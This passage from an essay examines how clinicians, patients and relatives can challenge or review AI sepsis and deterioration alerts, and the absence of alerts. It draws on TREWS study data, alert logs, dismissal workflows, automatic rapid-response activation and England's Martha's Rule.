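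Let *y* be 1 if the patient has sepsis and 0 if not. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches *y*, meaning an alert if the patient has sepsis and no alert otherwise. Nobody knows *y* when the decision is made, so the hospital accepts some risk of error by choosing a threshold, τ. Let *p(x)* be the true probability of sepsis among patients with features *x*. The *epistemically correct* decision is to raise an alert if *p(x)* > τ. But the model only estimates this probability, as *p̂*, and the recorded features, *x̃*, may be wrong. So the *actual decision* is to raise an alert if *p̂(x̃)* > τ.

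These definitions matter when someone reviews a case in which the model raised no alert. Suppose that a patient's true risk of sepsis was 10%, that the hospital's alert threshold corresponds to a risk of 25%, and that she developed sepsis. The missing alert was normatively wrong but epistemically correct, because the hospital had decided not to raise alerts for patients at her level of risk, even though one in ten of them will have sepsis. Her illness alone does not show that the model's risk estimate was wrong. It may be a reason to dispute the threshold, but Freiesleben and colleagues do not analyze the choice of threshold.

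They examine three methods of explanation, each paired with an expectation that people bring to it:

- A counterfactual gives a small change in the inputs that would reverse the result. People expect very similar patients to get the same result.
- LIME fits a simple linear model to the system's outputs around one case and estimates which way each input pushes them. People may expect a higher lactate never to lower the risk.
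- Anchors finds a set of conditions that almost guarantees the result for similar cases. People may think that other facts about the patient are sufficient reason for the opposite result.

They prove that, under certain conditions, when an explanation conflicts with a correct expectation, the model is wrong somewhere near this patient's measurements, though it may be right about this patient. In one of their counterexamples, slightly adapted here to sepsis, a single measurement runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true risk. The hospital wants an alert when the risk is above 50%. The model wrongly doubles the risk for values below 0.5, so it estimates 40% for a patient at 0.2 and raises no alert, but estimates 52% for a patient at 0.26 and raises one. A physician may rightly find it odd that such a small difference changes the result. The model is right not to raise an alert at 0.2, and its mistake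 is the alert at 0.26, where the true risk is only 26%.

Another illustration uses data on 1,000 German loan applicants. The researchers trained a decision tree without limiting its depth, so it overfitted, and then looked for the refused applicant whose result was easiest to reverse. This person would have received the loan by asking for 1,382 instead of 1,344. It is absurd that asking for more money would help, but this does not show that the applicant would have repaid the loan. The example involves no patients or users, so it does not show whether hospital staff dispute alerts more successfully when they have explanations.

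The argument is convincing if a challenge has to justify reversing the result, but Huang and Grote require only enough doubt to start a review. Freiesleben and colleagues would reply that almost every model is wrong somewhere, so an error on a similar case is a very weak signal. That is a good reason not to cancel an alert because of an explanation alone. It is a weaker objection to a bedside review, which may only require a nurse to spend two minutes with the patient.

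### Evidence that can overturn a result

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. Evidence of wrong input values is the most practical on a ward. If the record contains another patient's blood result, and the correct result would have moved the score across the threshold, the hospital can defend the original score only by questioning its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend letting people test the model with other inputs. Staff can already do a crude version of this with a monitoring model by correcting the value and seeing the next score. Although the stars in TREWS cannot show that an alert is right, clinicians can use them to decide which value to check first.

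A second kind is evidence that the model did not use, which Freiesleben and colleagues call *overruling evidence*. An emergency physician in the TREWS interviews said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". A daughter's observation that her father is not usually this confused may be such evidence, since the record may contain his confusion but not what is normal for him. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that taking more evidence into account cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the decision-maker uses it perfectly. Clinicians don't use evidence perfectly, and no model calculates how far a relative's observation should raise the risk, so the daughter has to persuade someone that hers matters.

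The third kind, *predictive multiplicity*, is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting point, and different choices can give different results for the same patient. Suppose a developer trains 100 equally good models that differ only in these choices, and 30 would raise an alert for a patient while 70 would not. Whichever result is correct, at least 30 models are wrong, so the chance that the hospital's model is wrong is at least about 30%, unless there is reason to think it is better than the others. The level of disagreement would be valuable to know when the system raises no alert, but a nurse cannot calculate it. The maker would have to train the extra models and show the result beside the score.

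A patient can't learn from any of this whether anyone has tested the model on people like them, or whether its maker has a conflict of interest. Ploug and Holm list both among the questions patients may reasonably ask. They argue that patients ask for explanations because they want more certainty, because the result surprised them, or because they suspect something is wrong. A suspicious patient often wants to contest the result, and information about the model's inner workings will rarely help. Ploug and Holm somewhat overstate their case when they describe current explanations as mostly general, since LIME and the stars in TREWS both concern an individual patient. But Freiesleben and colleagues' objection applies to individual explanations too.

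### What a lawyer would need

After a serious injury, a patient may need evidence that the hospital would prefer not to give. Court cases so far offer little guidance on what that evidence should be. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems*, analysed 31 database entries on AI in American health care, 12 about lawsuits and 19 about reported harms. Most involved insurers or state agencies that used software to refuse or reduce care, and none of the lawsuits was a malpractice claim.

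Mansi and Riedl suggest several reasons. Most physicians did not yet use such tools. In a survey of more than 1,200 primary care physicians, 23% used AI for clinical decision support. Companies also tended to withdraw bad tools after physicians complained. Patients may also be unable to tell that they have a claim. To sue a physician over the use of AI, a patient has to know that a system was involved and that the physician used it negligently. A patient whom a monitoring model did not flag is unlikely to know even that a system was involved.

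*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) distinguishes *legally informative* information, which covers people's rights and the rules, from *legally actionable* information, which is not about the law but can serve as evidence after harm occurs. A leaflet on how to complain is legally informative, while a physician's notes and a model's stored scores are legally actionable. The paper is a proposal and does not test any design, but the distinction shows that a hospital that gives patients only the leaflet leaves out information they could use as evidence.

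Access to technical records may not be enough either. Mansi and colleagues cite research on public defenders who had access to performance evaluations of forensic software but struggled to understand how people had developed and used the software. A hospital that releases a log should therefore explain each field in plain language and say what staff were supposed to do at each point.

### A log that makes a silence reviewable

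Missing records can prevent even the people who run a system from checking it. Henry and colleagues could not directly compare TREWS with the rule-based alert it replaced because they lacked records of the old alerts. Scores that did not trigger an alert are even easier to lose, since a hospital may see no reason to store them.

When no alert arrives, the log has to show whether the cause was a low score, missing data or a failed notification. In an invented example, a man of 74 with pneumonia arrives on a ward at eight in the evening. At five the next morning he goes to intensive care with sepsis, and no one on the ward has received an alert. The model runs every 15 minutes, and the table shows four of the log entries.

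| Time | Model version | Score | Threshold | Missing or old inputs | Alert sent | Delivered | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | 2.1 | None | 25 | Blood count missing | No | – | – |
| 22:00 | 2.1 | 14 | 25 | Breathing rate 5 hours old | No | – | – |
| 01:00 | 2.2 | 27 | 30 | None | No | – | – |
| 03:30 | 2.2 | 34 | 30 | None | 03:30 | No | No |

At 20:15, the model had no blood count and gave no score. The entry shows that he had no working monitoring then, which is different from being at low risk. If the software had stored a zero or nothing at all, the reviewer could not have known this.

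The score of 14 at 22:00 is less reassuring once the reviewer sees how old the breathing rate was. Suppose a nurse counted 28 breaths a minute at 21:30 and wrote it on paper. The reviewer can enter that number into version 2.1 to see what the score would have been. This works only if the hospital has kept the old version and stored every input as it stood at 22:00, because laboratories and staff sometimes correct values later.

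At 01:00, the patient's score was 27, below the alert threshold of 30. The hospital had raised the threshold from 25 when it installed a new version of the system at midnight. The two versions may use different scales, so a score of 27 in the new version doesn't show that the old one would have sent an alert. To find out, the reviewer has to run the old version, 2.1, on the same inputs. If the result is above 25, the update delayed the alert by at least two and a half hours.

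The model had identified the patient by 03:30 and sent an alert, but the nurse's telephone never confirmed receipt, so lowering the alert threshold would not have solved this problem. If the log had shown delivery at 03:31 and acknowledgement at 04:50, the reviewer would instead have to ask why the response took 79 minutes and how many other patients the nurse was looking after. Without delivery times, the hospital might blame the nurse for ignoring an alert she never received.

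The log does not show whether staff examined him, or whether they took the lack of alerts as a good sign. To find out, the reviewer needs the nursing notes and a timed entry for every concern that staff or relatives raised, with the name of the person they told. If his wife told a nurse at eleven that he was shivering, the entry would show that she warned staff four and a half hours before the model's first alert.

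## Challenging an alert at the bedside

A log helps with later review, but anyone who doubts an alert on the ward has to object while the protocol is already running. When an alert appears, someone checks the patient and the values behind the score. A clinician then confirms, dismisses, pauses or escalates the alert and may record why, and the protocol stops or continues. Hospitals have designed these steps differently, which affects how easily staff can stop a false alert and how easily they can miss a true one.

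TREWS is the best-documented case. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) analysed how clinicians responded to TREWS alerts at five Johns Hopkins hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020.

In this hypothetical example, a 61-year-old woman with asthma is on a medical ward. At 9.40 p.m. a sepsis alert appears beside her name because her heart is beating fast and her lactate is 2.8 (above 2 is high). Since supper she has had three doses of nebulised salbutamol, a drug that opens the airways and can raise both heart rate and lactate.

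### How the alert appears

An interrupting alert breaks into a clinician's other work with a pop-up window or a message to a pager or phone, while a passive alert goes unseen until someone looks. TREWS used a passive alert, an icon in the patient list. A physician who clicked on the icon saw the starred inputs, the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, and how far the patient's sepsis treatment had got. The page also included a question about whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, but the physician could leave without answering.

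Physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) evaluated 89% of the alerts, but they evaluated only 53% of all alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. A three-hour delay can use up most of the warning time an alert gives. The delay in treatment may have been shorter than the recorded delay, since a physician could examine and treat a patient without recording anything in TREWS.

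Some nurses prefer alerts that interrupt them. The 43 nurses Long surveyed for *Evaluation of User-Interface Alert Displays for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Sepsis* favoured pop-ups if the alert followed an established treatment protocol and concerned the patient's condition rather than regulatory guidelines. However, the rule-based alert that annoyed clinicians before TREWS was a pop-up, and a month of pop-ups might change the preference these nurses stated in survey sessions.

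If only one alert in seven is true, a pop-up interrupts staff with six false alerts for every true one, and they learn to dismiss it. This reduced response after many alarms that needed no action is called *alarm fatigue*. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, and attributes the figure to alarm fatigue and workload as much as to the model. The passive display may not explain the much higher figure at the TREWS hospitals, because the two systems also differ in their training data, what they predict and the institutional support they had.

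A hospital could show most alerts as an icon and send a message to someone's phone only when an alert has gone unanswered for an hour or its score is very high.

An unanswered alert differs from a dismissed one because it leaves no recorded judgement for a nurse or relative to question. Clinicians never evaluated 3,348 of the TREWS alerts on the system's page, and 430 of these were for patients whom the researchers later classed as septic.

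### Checking the patient and the inputs

In TREWS, a nurse could screen an alert first and pass it to a physician if the patient showed signs of new or worsening infection or an altered mental state. In the invented case, the nurse finds the woman clear-headed and without a fever. The woman says her heart always races after the nebuliser. The nurse looks up the time of the blood sample, which was 15 minutes after the third dose. The model may well have the salbutamol in its medication data, but it has no record of how this patient usually reacts to it.

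The patient could not have answered the alert herself, because TREWS accepted evaluations only from physicians and advanced practice providers. A patient who thinks an alert is wrong has to convince a nurse, who then has to convince one of them. She can help most by telling staff something they can check, such as a wrong weight, a recent dose or a long-standing abnormal result.

Having nurses screen patients after an automated alert can save physicians a lot of work. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where each alert prompted the bedside nurse to complete a second screen, and only a score of 4 or more led to a team huddle at the bedside. In one group of 895 alerts, nurses completed 503 screens, of which 40 were positive. In another group of 925, they completed 532, of which 12 were positive.

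So the nurses stopped more than nine out of ten of the alerts they screened. These counts alone don't show whether they were right, because that depends on how many of the children they screened out had sepsis. More than two in five alerts did not lead to a completed screen. Of the 92 nurses who answered a survey, 73% said the huddle addressed the bedside nurse's concerns, but only 45% thought the process changed patients' care.

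A shorter sepsis screen may be easier to finish. Hatfield (2025) reports that Our Lady of the Lake Health, an American health system, introduced a nurse-led advisory in its emergency department because the existing sepsis alerts were tedious. The advisory centres on two questions in the electronic record. The chief nursing officer who introduced it claims that it saves time and lives.

Some hospitals send the alert to nurses and physicians together. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluated one such arrangement on four general medicine units, where a high score started a joint workflow. Critical Care Reviews summarises a trial in which both saw the alert in the patient's record, along with a structured assessment and prompts to escalate. With a shared alert, the nurse doesn't have to persuade a physician that there is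 something to look at, but each may assume the other is dealing with it.

The hospital also has to decide what staff may start while the alert is in doubt. *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen* describes a hospital where a nurse whose patient screens positive must notify the physician and draw blood for lactate and cultures, but cannot start antibiotics without a physician's order. This division is sensible because the blood tests are a small burden on the patient and may settle the dispute, while antibiotics can cause harm if the alert is wrong. The patient can still refuse the blood draw, and staff should not treat her refusal as evidence about whether she has sepsis.

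### Confirming, dismissing, pausing and escalating

A physician who opened a TREWS alert could confirm that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information was available.

A clinician who confirms an alert is agreeing with it, and treatment usually starts then. Among septic patients, the median time from the alert to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and for several other differences. But clinicians probably confirm the clearest cases soonest and would have treated those patients quickly anyway, so the alert may not account for all of the 1.85 hours.

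Pausing the alert suits the woman with asthma because her physician has a good explanation for her lactate but cannot yet rule out an infection. He pauses it and orders another sample for 11.40 p.m. If her lactate has fallen to 1.6, he can dismiss the alert with more confidence. If it has risen to 3.4 although she has had no more salbutamol, his explanation has failed. A pause needs an end time and a named person to check the result, because otherwise the alert is in effect dismissed without anyone taking responsibility for that decision.

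Hospitals can reasonably disagree about who may dismiss an alert. Physicians have the training to weigh other diagnoses and the authority to order treatment. Nurses are closer to the patient and can usually respond sooner. If only physicians may dismiss alerts, a nurse who knows an alert is false must leave it active until a physician calls back.

A nurse's response to an alert can influence the physician's decision more than her formal powers suggest. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025), a study conducted with University Hospitals in Cleveland, examines how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect physicians' compliance with the care process. A physician who is on the telephone cannot see the patient, and may discount the alert if the nurse says "the alert went off, but he looks fine." Where nurses influence the outcome in this way, the hospital should record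 what they reported as well as what the physician decided.

A workable division of authority would let nurses pause an alert, physicians dismiss it, and either of them escalate it. Staff should not need anyone's agreement to escalate, because an unnecessary examination does much less harm than untreated sepsis. Escalation within the team means passing the alert to someone more senior. If that fails, a nurse or relative can make an escalation call to clinicians outside the team. Someone who thinks a confirmed alert is wrong can also make this call, although few people think to call for help because a patient is getting too much treatment.

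Designers also need to keep the diagnosis separate from the treatment. In TREWS, confirming an alert was linked to the standard set of sepsis treatments, which includes a large volume of fluid. The researchers suspected that physicians might dismiss true alerts on patients with heart failure, kidney disease or chronic lung disease, because so much fluid can harm them. But physicians dismissed alerts on septic patients with these conditions only 8% more often than on other septic patients, and the difference could be due to chance.

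A physician who agrees that a patient has sepsis but disagrees with the fluids the protocol calls for should be able to record both opinions, as an override. If she dismissed the alert instead, the next physician to open the record would read that the patient does not have sepsis.

### Recording a reason

Recording the reason for dismissing an alert helps the staff who care for the patient next. If the record says only "dismissed", a night nurse who finds the woman with asthma shivering at 2 a.m. cannot tell whether the earlier physician examined her. If it also says "lactate high after salbutamol, repeat at 11.40", the nurse knows the physician's reason and can check whether it still holds. The nurse can then dispute that reason, which is easier than disputing a colleague's overall judgement.

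Giving a reason takes time, and busy staff will pick whichever option closes the window. Confirming an alert and dismissing it also have to take equal effort. If confirming takes two minutes and dismissing takes one click, a tired physician has a reason to dismiss the alert that is unrelated to the patient. Henry and colleagues suggest that during busy shifts, clinicians may have thought it quicker to dismiss a TREWS alert than to evaluate it and complete the documentation.

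A short menu would cover most cases:

- an input is wrong or out of date;
- something other than infection explains the values;
- the patient is already receiving treatment for sepsis;
- the patient has declined this treatment.

A clinician could add a line of free text, and the software could fill in the time, the score and the name. Recording whether the clinician examined the patient or answered from another floor would also be useful. A clinician can give any of the four reasons without understanding how the model works.

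Someone also has to read the reasons staff give for dismissing alerts. TREWS had a feedback button that let staff question the system's behaviour, and the technical and clinical teams received weekly emails summarising how staff had answered alerts. These arrangements were modest, but they gave physicians a channel for their objections. Hospitals can also use accumulated dismissals to retune a model.

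### When a dismissed alert may return

After staff dismiss an alert, the software keeps scoring the patient, and the hospital has to decide how soon it can alert them again. Dismissing the alert achieves nothing if it returns immediately, as the old pop-up did, but if the delay is too long, staff may get no warning when the patient becomes ill later that day.

Hospitals mostly mute alerts for fixed periods. In the emergency department described in *Diagnostic accuracy of a screening electronic alert tool for severe sepsis*, the nurse answers an alert by paging a physician. The software then mutes further alerts for 48 hours if staff suspect severe sepsis and for 24 hours if they don't. The longer period makes sense because those patients are presumably receiving treatment. The shorter one is harder to defend, because a patient whom staff have wrongly judged not to have sepsis has no working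 alert for a day.

DIHI, Duke University's institute for health innovation, describes a model that updates its predictions of deterioration every 20 minutes and pauses notifications for six hours after each alert. The pause limits alarm fatigue and leaves time for new data to arrive. It applies whether or not staff agree with the alert, so they have no incentive to dismiss an alert just to silence it. But six hours is long compared with the course of sepsis, and close to the eight-hour mute that performed badly in the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues.

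A rule based on change would work better than a time limit alone. The software could mute a dismissed alert until the score rises by a set amount or a new abnormal result arrives, for perhaps six hours at most. The second alert would show what had changed since the dismissal, giving the physician a reason to look again. Any nurse should also be able to unmute an alert early, since she may change her mind about a patient before the software has new data.

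### How often clinicians were right

The TREWS figures show how such a procedure works over two years of ordinary use. Henry and colleagues later used the records to classify which patients had sepsis, and compared the clinicians' answers with that classification. Some cells in this table are differences between their counts.

| Clinician's answer | Later classed as septic | Not classed as septic | Total |
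|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Evaluated, not confirmed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
| Never evaluated | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 |
| Total | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |

These counts come from the 2021 preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. The interview study by Henry and colleagues cites that version for the same 31,591 alerts and the same rates (89% evaluated and 38% confirmed). "Not confirmed" is a safer label than "dismissed" because the page also had a pause option, and the preprint counts only confirmations and dismissals.

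If the classification is correct, clinicians who challenged an alert were usually right. They declined to confirm 17,599 alerts, and 87% of these were for patients without sepsis. If every alert had led straight to treatment, more than 15,000 additional patients would have been treated for sepsis they did not have.

Clinicians still made many wrong challenges. They did not confirm 2,215 (29%) of the 7,603 alerts they evaluated on septic patients. TREWS never flagged another 1,772 septic patients, so clinicians at these hospitals failed to act on correct alerts at least as often as the model failed to raise one. Some of the 2,215 patients were probably already receiving antibiotics, in which case a dismissal did them little harm.

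Confirmations were less reliable than dismissals, since almost half involved patients who were not classed as septic. Many of these 5,256 patients may have had an infection that needed antibiotics without meeting the definition of sepsis, so their treatment may still have been justified. But a nurse or relative who doubts a confirmed alert has a reasonable case for asking the physician to reconsider, because the physician and the software can agree and both be wrong. Henry and colleagues did not measure how much unnecessary antibiotic treatment the alerts led to, and left that question to later research.

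### Why the classification is itself disputable

No test for sepsis is perfect, so the researchers classified patients by applying a set of rules to their records. The rules combine symptoms and medical orders that indicate a suspected infection with organ dysfunction within 48 hours. They also account for other illnesses that could explain the dysfunction.

As in the study by Wong and colleagues, clinicians write the orders that help determine whether the rules class a patient as septic. Suppose two patients have the same low blood pressure and mild confusion, and TREWS raises an alert for both. One physician confirms the alert and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The other dismisses it, blames dehydration and gives fluids. The first patient's record now contains a suspected infection, so the rules will probably class him as septic. The second patient's record may not, so the rules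 may class him as free of sepsis. Both physicians would then count as right, whether or not their patients had sepsis.

This circularity makes the clinicians look more accurate than they were, because the cell with 15,384 alerts includes some wrong dismissals. The true number of wrong dismissals could be higher than 2,215. A related problem can make a model look more useful than it is, because an alert that follows the physician's own suspicion is easy to confirm but adds little. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that Epic's sepsis model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers restricted it to data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

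Timing creates an error in the opposite direction. The question on the TREWS page was whether the patient had sepsis *now*, but the classification covers the whole stay. A physician who correctly dismissed an alert on Monday would count as wrong if the patient developed sepsis on Wednesday. Henry and colleagues also accept that some patients classed as septic may have had a condition that only resembles sepsis, and that experts do not agree on the best way to identify sepsis from records.

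The true number could therefore be higher or lower than 2,215. A hospital that wants a better estimate could ask physicians from another hospital to read a sample of the charts, with the alert and the answer to it removed. They could often guess the answer from the treatment that followed, but they could also notice symptoms that nobody acted on, which the rules can miss.

### When clinicians wrongly dismissed alerts

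Henry and colleagues studied a more strictly defined group of 2,463 septic patients to find factors associated with wrongly dismissing an alert. None had an antibiotic order before the alert, all received antibiotics within 24 hours after it, and a clinician answered the alert within three hours. They also received at least four days of antibiotics, unless they died or left the hospital's care sooner. Clinicians confirmed 1,751 of these alerts and dismissed 712.

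The table gives risk ratios, adjusted for the other factors in the study. A ratio of 1.28 means clinicians were 28% more likely to dismiss the alert, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely to dismiss it.

| Circumstance | Risk ratio for dismissal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill overall | 1.46 | 1.28–1.66 |
| Key signs of sepsis absent | 1.28 | 1.06–1.45 |
| Alert between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. | 1.20 | 1.09–1.33 |
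| Alert between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. | 1.19 | 1.07–1.36 |
| Patient older than 70 | 0.69 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Clinician had evaluated an alert in the past 30 days | 0.66 | 0.56–0.73 |
| Clinician worked in the emergency department | 0.47 | 0.40–0.54 |

"Key signs absent" means that the patient had at most one of three signs: a high lactate, an abnormal white blood cell count, and a fever or low temperature. Physicians presumably dismissed these alerts because the patient did not look septic, but early detection is most useful for patients who do not look septic yet. The result for severely ill patients probably has a different cause, which is that a patient's several serious problems can provide other explanations for every abnormal value.

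The study does not show that a dismissal is more likely to be wrong when the key signs are absent. It measured how often clinicians dismissed alerts for patients who had sepsis, whereas a nurse at the bedside knows that the physician has dismissed the alert and wants to know whether the patient has sepsis. Alerts for patients without the key signs may also be false more often, in which case most dismissals of them would still be correct. The table is better evidence about where a hospital should look for wrong dismissals than about whether a particular dismissal is wrong.

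Henry and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads explain the evening and night results, and propose extra support teams at peak hours. Their data only partly support this explanation, because neither high numbers of new admissions nor high numbers of recent alerts made wrong dismissal more likely after adjustment. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the adjusted ratio for the day shift was above 1 too, at 1.12, and not every shift can be worse than the rest of the day. The pattern was clearer before adjustment, with a ratio of 0.87 for the day and 1.15 for the night. Fewer senior staff, poorer handovers and tiredness are also possible causes.

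The strict criteria leave out what may be the worst cases, in which a physician dismissed an alert and nobody gave antibiotics for the next 24 hours. The study counts a dismissal as wrong only if someone started antibiotics within that time and then continued them, so the 712 cases are mistakes that the hospital noticed fairly soon.

The low ratios for emergency staff and recent users suggest that familiarity helps, but these clinicians may also have confirmed alerts more readily in general, including false ones. The analysis covers only septic patients, so a clinician who confirmed every alert would have a perfect record. A hospital that uses these results to train its staff should check that they are getting better at telling true alerts from false ones, not just confirming more alerts.

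Checking dismissed alerts is probably more useful than banning dismissals. When someone dismisses a high-scoring alert at night, the hospital could ask another clinician to see the patient within an hour or two, particularly on a ward where staff rarely see such alerts. A nurse who disagrees with a dismissal could request the same review without having to prove that the physician was wrong.

### When the model calls the response team itself

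Everything so far applies when somebody answers the alert before the main consequence follows. Some hospitals have removed that step. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues in which the software itself activated the rapid response team, a group of clinicians who come to patients in sudden decline.

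The system uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk of serious decline in general, not only sepsis. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that when the score passes 60, the software sends a message directly to the on-duty team's mobile devices. The treating nurse and physician do not have to agree first.

The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey, according to Choose New Jersey's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patient Deterioration*. News 12 (2026) reports that the in-hospital death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterward, and that the odds of death fell by 18% after adjustment for risk. If the two death rates are unadjusted, the odds fell by about 24% before adjustment, so some of the improvement came from differences between the patients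 treated before and after the system was introduced.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes at the hospitals, and the researchers do not claim that it can. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, they think that staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic notifications probably worked together. The study is therefore encouraging about the combined measures, but it is weak evidence that removing the clinician's chance to dismiss an alert saved lives.

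The index is also not especially accurate. Edelson (2024) compared several early warning scores and found that the Epic Deterioration Index had the lowest precision and was less accurate than the National Early Warning Score, which does not use AI. HIT Consultant, however, describes scores above 60 as having high precision for severe decline or death. Both can be true, because precision normally rises with the threshold, and a tool can be precise at high scores but still less precise than its rivals. A mediocre score that skilled staff always respond to at the bedside might also help patients more than an excellent one that staff ignore.

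With automatic activation, staff can no longer prevent the team from being called by disputing the alert, but they can dispute several other things, including what happens when the team arrives. The team examines the patient and can leave if it decides that nothing is wrong. This is in effect a fast review by people from outside the treating team, and for most false alerts the patient loses only some sleep. The treating nurse should say at once if she thinks the score is wrong and why, because she knows the patient and the team doesn't. If she could cancel the call by telephone, alerts could again be dismissed without anyone examining the patient, so it is reasonable to let people stand the team down only at the bedside.

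According to HIT Consultant, the hospital has also set the software to block the message if the patient already has intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert within the past six hours. These rules depend on an accurate record. Suppose a dying man tells his physician at noon that he wants comfort care only, and the physician has not entered the order by three, when his score passes 60. The team will arrive ready to resuscitate him. His family can object, and the team should stop and ask the physician, but the lasting remedy is to correct the record before the next score. The six-hour rule carries the opposite risk, because it can block the message when a patient gets worse soon after the team leaves.

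Clinicians might also challenge an alert because another patient needs the team more urgently. Cheng reports that rapid response activations rose. If a nurse calls the team to a patient who has turned grey while the software calls it to another patient whose score is 61, someone has to choose between them. The hospital should tell the team that a message from the software does not outrank a call from a person who is looking at the patient. It should also count how often the team finds nothing to do, because a nurse who thinks automatic calls are keeping the team from sicker patients will need that figure to argue for a higher threshold.

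In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a monitoring system automatically calls doctors to a patient, no human takes part in the call, which removes one obstacle to a claim. But a visit from doctors probably doesn't affect her significantly, and if they move her to intensive care, people have made that decision.

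The New Jersey researchers are now evaluating whether to act earlier, when a patient's score is rising rapidly. These patients may still look well when the team arrives, a problem that led the TREWS developers to delay their alerts. The team will need to know what made the score rise, and to agree with the ward staff on who will check the patient again and when.

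## Challenging a silence

An alert gives staff something to confirm or dismiss. When a monitoring model raises no alert, a person who thinks the patient is getting worse has to start the challenge without a prompt from the software, and may also have to persuade staff who take the low score as a sign that the patient is well.

Staff have some reason to be reassured when a monitoring system raises no alert. At the five hospitals that used TREWS, about 437,800 patient encounters passed without an alert, and the researchers later classed 1,772 of them, or one in 247, as septic. But those 1,772 were 18% of all septic encounters, which amounts to three or four missed patients a week at each hospital over two years.

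One in 247 is also an average over everyone without an alert, including patients nobody was worried about. Suppose relatives report new confusion 20 times as often for patients with sepsis as for patients without it (an invented figure). If a daughter reports new confusion in her mother, who has had no alert, the mother's odds of sepsis rise from 1:246 to 20:246, a risk of about 7.5%, or one in 13. This assumes that confusion is as informative in patients without an alert as in other patients, which is reasonable if the model has no information about how the mother normally behaves. A nurse who tells the daughter that the score is fine is giving her the average risk, even though her report is a reason to think her mother's risk is higher.

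Monitoring can also change how closely staff watch patients. According to guidance published by the American Academy of Family Physicians, continuous bedside monitoring of children can create a "false sense of security", and hospitals should not use it in place of hourly safety checks.

### Finding out why there was no alert

A silence can have several causes, and each needs a different check.

| Cause | Example | Check that exposes it |
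|---|---|---|
| Failed notification | The score crossed the threshold, but the nurse's phone received nothing | Open the current score and compare it with the threshold, then send a test alert |
| Missing or old data | Nobody has counted the patient's breaths since the afternoon | Look at the time of each input, take the overdue measurements and wait for the next score |
| Biased data | A sensor overestimates the patient's oxygen | Measure the same thing by another method |
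| Low score from sound data | The illness does not yet show in anything the model uses | Examine the patient without relying on the score |

The first two checks take a minute or two if the screen shows the score and the times. But the search for a cause should not delay the examination, because the examination helps the patient whichever cause is right.

Missing data are common. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a systematic review of how hospitals notice deteriorating patients and call for help, found gaps in recorded vital signs in all 11 papers it examined on monitoring. In one study of five hospitals, only 17% of patients had complete records of vital signs and of medical and nursing reviews after major surgery. The review also repeatedly found that breathing rate was poorly recorded. A model that fills such gaps with typical values, or carries old ones forward,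 can give a low score to a patient whom nobody has measured.

A relative can sometimes correct a score by supplying missing information, without having to argue that the score should be ignored. English hospitals score adults with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. New confusion adds three points, enough by itself to call for an urgent review by a ward clinician. A nurse who has never met the patient may not realise that the confusion is new. If the patient's daughter says that her mother was doing a crossword at lunchtime, the nurse can record the confusion as new and add the three points.

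Biased data are harder to notice because the record looks complete. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from light that passes through the skin. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* defines *occult hypoxaemia* as an arterial oxygen saturation below 88% when the oximeter shows 92% or more. It cites research that found the condition more often in Black than in white patients in intensive care. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* lists delayed treatment and premature discharge among the possible consequences.

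Suppose a breathless patient's oximeter shows 94% when her true saturation is 87%. On the standard NEWS scale, the displayed value adds one point, while the true value would add three and trigger a review. Taking another reading with the same oximeter will probably repeat the error. A blood sample from an artery can reveal the error, but the sample is painful and staff need a reason to take one. Her breathlessness is a good reason, even though the reading looks normal.

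### Martha's Rule

If the ward team does not respond, the patient needs a way to reach other clinicians, whatever the score. In England the main route is Martha's Rule, which lets patients, relatives and staff make an escalation call. The rule is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who injured her pancreas in a cycling accident, developed sepsis in hospital and died in 2021. Her family had raised concerns that staff did not act on, and in 2022 a coroner found that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier.

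NHS England's *Martha's Rule* sets out three components:

1. Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answer in a structured way.
2. Any member of staff can ask a different team for a review at any time if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.
3. Patients, relatives and carers can use the same route, and the hospital must advertise it.

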